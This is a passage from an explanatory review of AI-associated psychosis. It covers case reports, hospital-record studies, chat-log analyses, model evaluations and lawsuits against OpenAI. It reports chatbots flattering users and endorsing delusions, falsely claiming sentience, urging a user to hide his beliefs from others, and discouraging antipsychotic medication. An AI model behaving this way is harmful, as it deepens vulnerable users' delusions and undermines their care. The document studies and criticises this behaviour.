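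Pierre was pessimistic that the companies would make chatbots safer voluntarily. He wrote that industries like tobacco have often made their products safer only after regulation or class action lawsuits, and that in early 2026 chatbot companies were struggling to make a profit while the US administration opposed regulating them. He also pointed to the backlash when OpenAI released GPT-5, which was less sycophantic than its predecessor. To him, this suggested that the sycophancy that makes some people vulnerable also makes chatbots popular. That is plausible, though the users who complained may have missed other things about the old model. OpenAI's earlier withdrawal of the overly flattering GPT-4o update also suggests that commercial pressure does not always favor sycophancy.

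Pierre worried more about people who are not psychotic. In *Can AI chatbots validate delusional thinking?* (2025), an opinion article in The BMJ, he had called AI-associated psychosis a "canary in the coal mine", an early warning of a wider problem. He argued that chatbots that encourage delusions in a few patients might also encourage conspiracy theories, science denial and political propaganda among many other people. According to UCSF's 2026 article on the case, he also noted comparisons of chatbots with a Ouija board and a "psychic's con". By the time of his reply, he thought the deliberate use of AI for propaganda would probably become a much greater danger than AI-associated psychosis, and one that neither users nor chatbot makers could control.

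*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) supports part of this argument. In its experiments, language models could raise belief in conspiracy theories as well as debunk them. It is less clear whether psychosis is a good early warning sign. Ms. A had gone without sleep and was taking a stimulant, but people can believe a persuasive falsehood without either, so chatbots could spread propaganda very effectively without making anyone psychotic.

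### A screening questionnaire

Sarma's research group at UCSF is developing a questionnaire for problematic chatbot use, which he described to UCSF Magazine in autumn 2026. It starts from the questions that psychiatrists already ask about gambling and internet gaming: whether people are honest with others about what they are doing, whether it affects their work or studies, and whether they have tried to stop and failed. The group has added three possible factors:

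- Functional dependence, when a person can no longer complete tasks without a chatbot.
- Relational dependence, when a person would rather talk to a chatbot than to family or friends, or feels that it understands them better than anyone else.
- A factor related to AI literacy, which covers how often a person believes AI over a human expert and whether they think the chatbot has real feelings or consciousness.

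Relational dependence resembles immersion, and the questions about trusting AI over experts resemble deification. Sarma says that no single factor is necessarily a problem but that the combination "may be concerning". This caution is sensible because many healthy people would answer yes to one of the questions.

The questionnaire might have detected Ms. A's habits between her two admissions. It probably would have missed her before the first, because a day or two of chatbot use leaves little time to become dependent or to try and fail to quit. Jutla might also object that the group borrowed its approach from gambling, where he thinks the focus on individual users let the industry escape much of the blame. Still, a doctor can question a patient but has no access to the product's design.

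### Regulators and courts

*The Rise of "AI Psychosis"*, by Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues, describes seven lawsuits from November 2025 that accuse OpenAI of causing psychosis and other harm. In December 2025, China's internet regulator proposed requiring annual safety tests for large services and banning chatbots from encouraging suicide, according to *Chatbot psychosis*, a copy of a Wikipedia article. The proposed ban does not deal directly with delusions.

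The American states' cases against OpenAI do involve delusions. Florida sued the company in June 2026, and on 14 October the attorneys general of Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued it in their own state courts. AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026) reports that they accuse OpenAI of breaking consumer protection laws, partly on the grounds that ChatGPT encourages paranoia. The states argue that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable and engaging to win users' trust and then abused that trust by reinforcing their delusions, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). These are allegations, but the states blame ChatGPT's design, much as Jutla does. Seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans, and they sued even though their party's federal administration dislikes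 AI regulation.

OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and will keep adding safeguards. It listed parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users. Of these, only the break reminders would be of much use to an adult like Ms. A.

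## What other kinds of evidence have found since

Pierre and colleagues expected that as more cases appeared, researchers could estimate how common AI-associated psychosis is and compare the rates of AI-induced and AI-exacerbated cases. Doctors have since published more case reports and searched hospital records for mentions of chatbots. Other researchers have collected chat logs from people who say a chatbot harmed them, and have tested how chatbots answer delusional messages.

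### Later case reports

Like Ms. A, most of the later patients had other possible causes of psychosis. Caldwell and Ho treated a 41-year-old man who had previously had a drug-induced psychosis. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties who became manic after taking magic mushrooms, ketamine and cocaine. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who came to a British hospital with a slight fever, confusion and a week of insomnia. The exception is a Danish man in his twenties, whose psychiatrists made his case public in August 2026.

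| Patient | Earlier mental illness | Drugs and medicines | Sleep beforehand | Chat log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. A, 26 | Depression, anxiety, ADHD | Methylphenidate, venlafaxine | "36-hour sleep deficit", then a sleepless night | Doctors read it |
| Man, 41 (Caldwell and Ho) | Drug-induced psychosis, anxiety | Cannabis, testosterone, growth hormone | Minimal | None mentioned |
| Man in his thirties (Shah and Morrin) | None | Magic mushrooms, ketamine, cocaine, alcohol | About 5 hours over six nights | Doctors read one conversation |
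| Girl, 13 (Aquilina) | Anxiety and depressive symptoms | High-caffeine energy drinks | Total insomnia for a week | Parents found thousands of messages |
| Danish man in his twenties | None | Occasional alcohol | About 8 hours a night | Psychiatrist read it months later |

Four of the five had lost sleep, and in at least two of the later cases the chatbot may have been part of the reason. The 41-year-old slept little because he was working longer and longer hours with AI, and Caldwell and Ho suspected a loop in which the lost sleep made his symptoms worse. The girl later recalled staying up for five hours at night talking to a chatbot that was "like a replacement friend". Both cases lend some support to the idea that ChatGPT kept Ms. A awake on her second night.

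The man in his thirties was using GPT-4o, and its replies closely resembled those Ms. A received. It told him "You're not crazy", then suggested that he might be "a prototype for what's next". In another message it said he was "brushing up against the edge of what's possible". Ms. A's chatbot had told her that she wasn't crazy and was "at the edge of something". The two patients had quite different delusions, so these may have been stock phrases that GPT-4o produced for many users. Shah and Morrin thought the drugs were the more likely cause of the man's illness and called any contribution from the chatbot speculative.

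ChatGPT may also have harmed him by interfering with his treatment. It discouraged him from taking olanzapine, an antipsychotic, and he cited its advice when he refused the drug in the emergency department. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk*, a 2026 review by Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin, describes a 19-year-old whose psychosis seemed resistant to medication until his doctors found that a chatbot was encouraging him not to take it. The published account of Ms. A describes nothing similar.

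The girl's chatbot had falsely told her that someone she liked returned her feelings and had suggested that she had supernatural powers. Her doctors found no underlying physical disease, and her mania cleared within three weeks. About two months after she came to hospital, she became depressed, and her final diagnosis was bipolar affective disorder. She had a family history of mood disorder. Bipolar disorder also remained a possibility for Ms. A.

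The Danish man is the best candidate for an AI-induced case. He uploaded about 200 pages of his diary to ChatGPT and asked for a psychological assessment, then used it intensively for weeks. He came to believe that he belonged to a secret resistance movement and could protect Europe from American tariffs by predicting the stock market. ChatGPT encouraged these beliefs and urged him to hide them from people who did not understand him. He thinks he would never have become ill without ChatGPT, and his doctors agree. But he was also under severe strain, with a close relative dying and both parents newly ill. Bipolar disorder is another possible explanation, since it often begins in the twenties. He was well seven months after discharge, but that is too soon to rule it out.

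Sycophancy may matter less in some cases. "Alice", a woman in her early forties with no psychiatric history, spent eight to ten hours a day writing stories with an AI platform and then began hearing voices that resembled her characters. Until shortly before her admission she knew the stories were fiction, so the program's replies had not simply confirmed a delusion she already held.

Adding up such reports would not show how common AI-associated psychosis is, because doctors tend to write up the patients they find striking. The counts can also be misleading. The 35 "clinical cases" that Abesadze and colleagues refer to are publications, including opinion articles, a survey of 1,004 students and a review of 36 cases from the media.

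### Hospital records

Searching hospital records can reveal cases that no doctor has published. Østergaard's group searched notes on nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in central Denmark, written from September 2022 to June 2025. According to Aarhus University's *New research*, the group looked for terms such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT" and found 38 patients whose chatbot use seemed to have worsened their mental illness. Delusions were the main problem in 11 of them. The others had problems such as suicidal thoughts, eating disorders and mania.

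Østergaard calls these cases "the tip of the iceberg". The patient notes probably do miss many cases, since staff did not routinely ask about chatbots. The Danish man in the table mentioned ChatGPT when he arrived at hospital, but nobody followed this up. Its role became known only after he read a newspaper article about American cases, some six months after his discharge. But the search could also have counted too many patients, because the reviewers included anyone whose chatbot use had "potentially" contributed to their symptoms.

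Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched notes from December 2022 to April 2026 at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. Among 215,712 patients, they found 73 with a psychotic disorder and a relevant mention of AI. Of these, 17 used chatbots for neutral purposes, such as looking up recipes. Another 28 had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use, which supports Pierre and colleagues' point that delusions incorporate current technology. In the remaining 28, chatbot use had made the psychosis worse, and the researchers count only these cases as AI psychosis.

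Of those 28 patients, 17 were in their first psychotic episode, a much larger share than in the other two groups. But 25 of the 28 had a history of psychiatric medication, including at least 14 of the 17 in a first episode. Ms. A had a similar background. Bergson and colleagues also note that 24 of the 28 cases came after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. This is weak evidence that GPT-4o contributed, because chatbot use and doctors' awareness of it were growing at the same time, and only 15 of the records named ChatGPT.

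The Vanderbilt team then sorted the 28 cases into the four categories that Torous and his colleagues had proposed:

- A catalyst sets off new symptoms in someone who was previously healthy.
- An amplifier worsens existing symptoms by validating distorted ideas.
- A co-author develops a harmful story with the user through repeated dialogue.
- An object is the subject of the patient's delusions.

They classed the chatbot as an amplifier in 18 cases, an object in six, a catalyst in three and a co-author in none. One case fitted no category.

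Ms. A does not fit neatly into any of these categories either. A catalyst, by definition, affects someone who was previously healthy, but she had three psychiatric diagnoses. She had no known psychotic symptoms for ChatGPT to amplify, unless her magical thinking counts. Even within her first episode, ChatGPT was both a co-author of her delusion and, because she believed it was testing her, an object of it. The problem is that "catalyst" and "amplifier" describe the chatbot's effect on the illness, while "co-author" and "object" describe its place in the delusion, so one patient can need a label of each kind.

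The 28 patients make up 0.013% of those who received mental health care. Bergson and colleagues say this figure "converges" with OpenAI's October 2025 estimate that 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, which Shah and Morrin put at 560,000 people. But the two percentages measure different things. OpenAI's estimate is a share of all chatbot users active in a single week, and it includes people with possible signs of illness whether or not the chatbot affected them. The Vanderbilt figure is a share of psychiatric patients seen over more than three years, many of whom may never have used a chatbot, and it includes only those with a diagnosis and a note linking chatbot use to worse symptoms. The Danish figure also happens to be about 0.07% of patients, even though it includes eating disorders.

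### Chat logs from other users

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, analysed 391,562 messages from 19 users. They recruited people who said chatbots had harmed them psychologically, using a survey, the Human Line Project (a support organisation) and referrals from journalists. They excluded logs that showed no evidence of delusions, eight that were not in English and some that were hard to process. Because the study describes conversations that went badly, it cannot show how often such conversations occur or whether chatbots reply differently to users who stay well.

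Moore and colleagues used a language model to label the messages and checked a sample by hand. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, and in 21.2% the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. Romantic messages and claims of sentience were much more common in longer conversations, but the researchers say these topics could be either a cause or a result of heavy use. The direction of causation is also unclear for Pierre's "dose effect".

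Pierre and colleagues analysed the transcripts of their patient, Ms. A, contrary to what the paper states, though they did not label them message by message. They also had her medical history, which the larger study generally lacked for its participants and would have needed to distinguish induced from exacerbated cases.

Researchers at UCSF and Stanford have planned a study that would pair patients' chat logs with their medical records. In October 2026 Bergson and colleagues were still calling for studies that follow patients over time and include their logs.

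### Tests of the models

In March 2026, Elaine Shen and colleagues, including Jutla, published a test in *JAMA Psychiatry* of three versions of ChatGPT: GPT-4o, GPT-5 Auto (the paid default from August to November 2025) and the free version. They gave each version 79 messages with signs of psychosis and 79 similar messages without them. Clinicians rated the replies without knowing which version had produced them.

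David Gratzer, who quotes the paper in his psychiatry newsletter, gives odds ratios of 25.84 for the free version and 8.53 for GPT-5 Auto. These compare the odds that a reply was rated less appropriate when the message was psychotic with the odds when it was ordinary. Psychiatric News Alert's *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users' Psychotic Ideations* (2026) gives 43 and nine, possibly because the paper also analysed each version separately. The headline of Dolan (2026), *ChatGPT's free version is 26 times more likely to respond inappropriately*, presents the odds ratio as a ratio of probabilities, which exaggerates the difference. If 5% of ordinary messages received a poor reply, an odds ratio of 25.84 would mean that about 58% of psychotic messages did, which is less than twelve times the rate.

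Shen's team tested only single messages, whereas Ms. A's conversation lasted all night. In *"AI Psychosis" in Context* (2026), Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues tested the effect of a long conversation. In September 2025 a researcher played "Lee", a depressed and withdrawn man who becomes convinced that reality is a computer simulation, in a 116-turn exchange with GPT-5 Instant. The team then sent five models test messages from Lee, such as ones about stopping his medication or hiding his beliefs from a psychiatrist. These messages followed the full exchange, its first 50 turns or no earlier conversation. Human coders scored the replies for risk from 0 to 3.

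GPT-4o's average risk score rose from 0.77 with no conversation history to 2.12 with the full history. When Lee wondered whether he was unwell, it replied that "the glitches are real". Of the newer models, GPT-5.2 Instant averaged 0.12, Claude Opus 4.5 0.26, Gemini 3 Pro 1.60 and Grok 4.1 Fast 1.91. Developers released all four within about a month of each other in late 2025, so age can't explain the differences. The team generated only one reply to nearly every test message and took all the history from one invented conversation.

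In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) took 589 excerpts of real conversations from 18 users in their collection of logs and had other models answer the users' messages. GPT-4o scored 50.3% for delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a user's delusion, compared with 15.6% for GPT-5.4. But GPT-4 Turbo, which is older than GPT-4o, scored 32.3%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 64.1%. OpenAI's models have improved a great deal since GPT-4o, but newer models are not always safer. GPT-5.1 did the scoring, which might favour OpenAI's models, although Qwen3.5-9B, a small model from another developer, scored even lower than GPT-5.4.

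These results give only limited support to Ms. A's remark that GPT-5 was "much harder to manipulate". Jutla told Dolan that his team saw no difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5. In the exchange with Lee, GPT-5 Instant took the name "Anima", claimed it was becoming conscious and helped him keep a log of evidence for the simulation. The researcher had set out to escalate that conversation, and Ms. A may have pushed less hard or used a different version of GPT-5. OpenAI released GPT-5.2, its first model to do well in these tests, in December 2025, after her second episode.

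The two studies of long conversations had conflicting results on the effect of length. Nicholls and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 became safer with more history, but in *DelusionEval*, GPT-5.4 showed more delusional behaviour when it received more of the earlier messages. Lee's delusions may have become so obvious that a careful model could hardly miss them, whereas real conversations can drift for hundreds of messages without such a clear signal.

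### Where the evidence agrees and clashes

The logs, the model tests and the transcript from Shah and Morrin all show that GPT-4o's encouragement of Ms. A was far from unusual, but not how often such encouragement makes anyone ill. Most of the patients in the case reports and the Vanderbilt study had a psychiatric history or another risk factor, but both cover people already in psychiatric care, so they would not include anyone who became deluded and recovered without seeing a doctor.

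The findings conflict most clearly on whether chatbots co-author delusions. The Vanderbilt team found no co-author cases, while Moore and colleagues report that chatbots often helped to create or encourage the delusions in their logs. This is probably because a doctor's note may mention that a patient used ChatGPT without recording its replies. If Ms. A's doctors had not read her logs, their notes might have contained little more than her beliefs about her brother and about ChatGPT testing her. Someone working from those notes could easily have classified her case as "object".

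Vanderbilt's three catalyst cases and 18 amplifier cases are the nearest available figures for the split that Pierre and colleagues hoped to measure. These numbers fit Pierre's view that chatbots worsen psychosis much more often than they create it. However, the raters initially disagreed about the category in roughly one case in six, which would be four or five patients, more than the number in the catalyst group.
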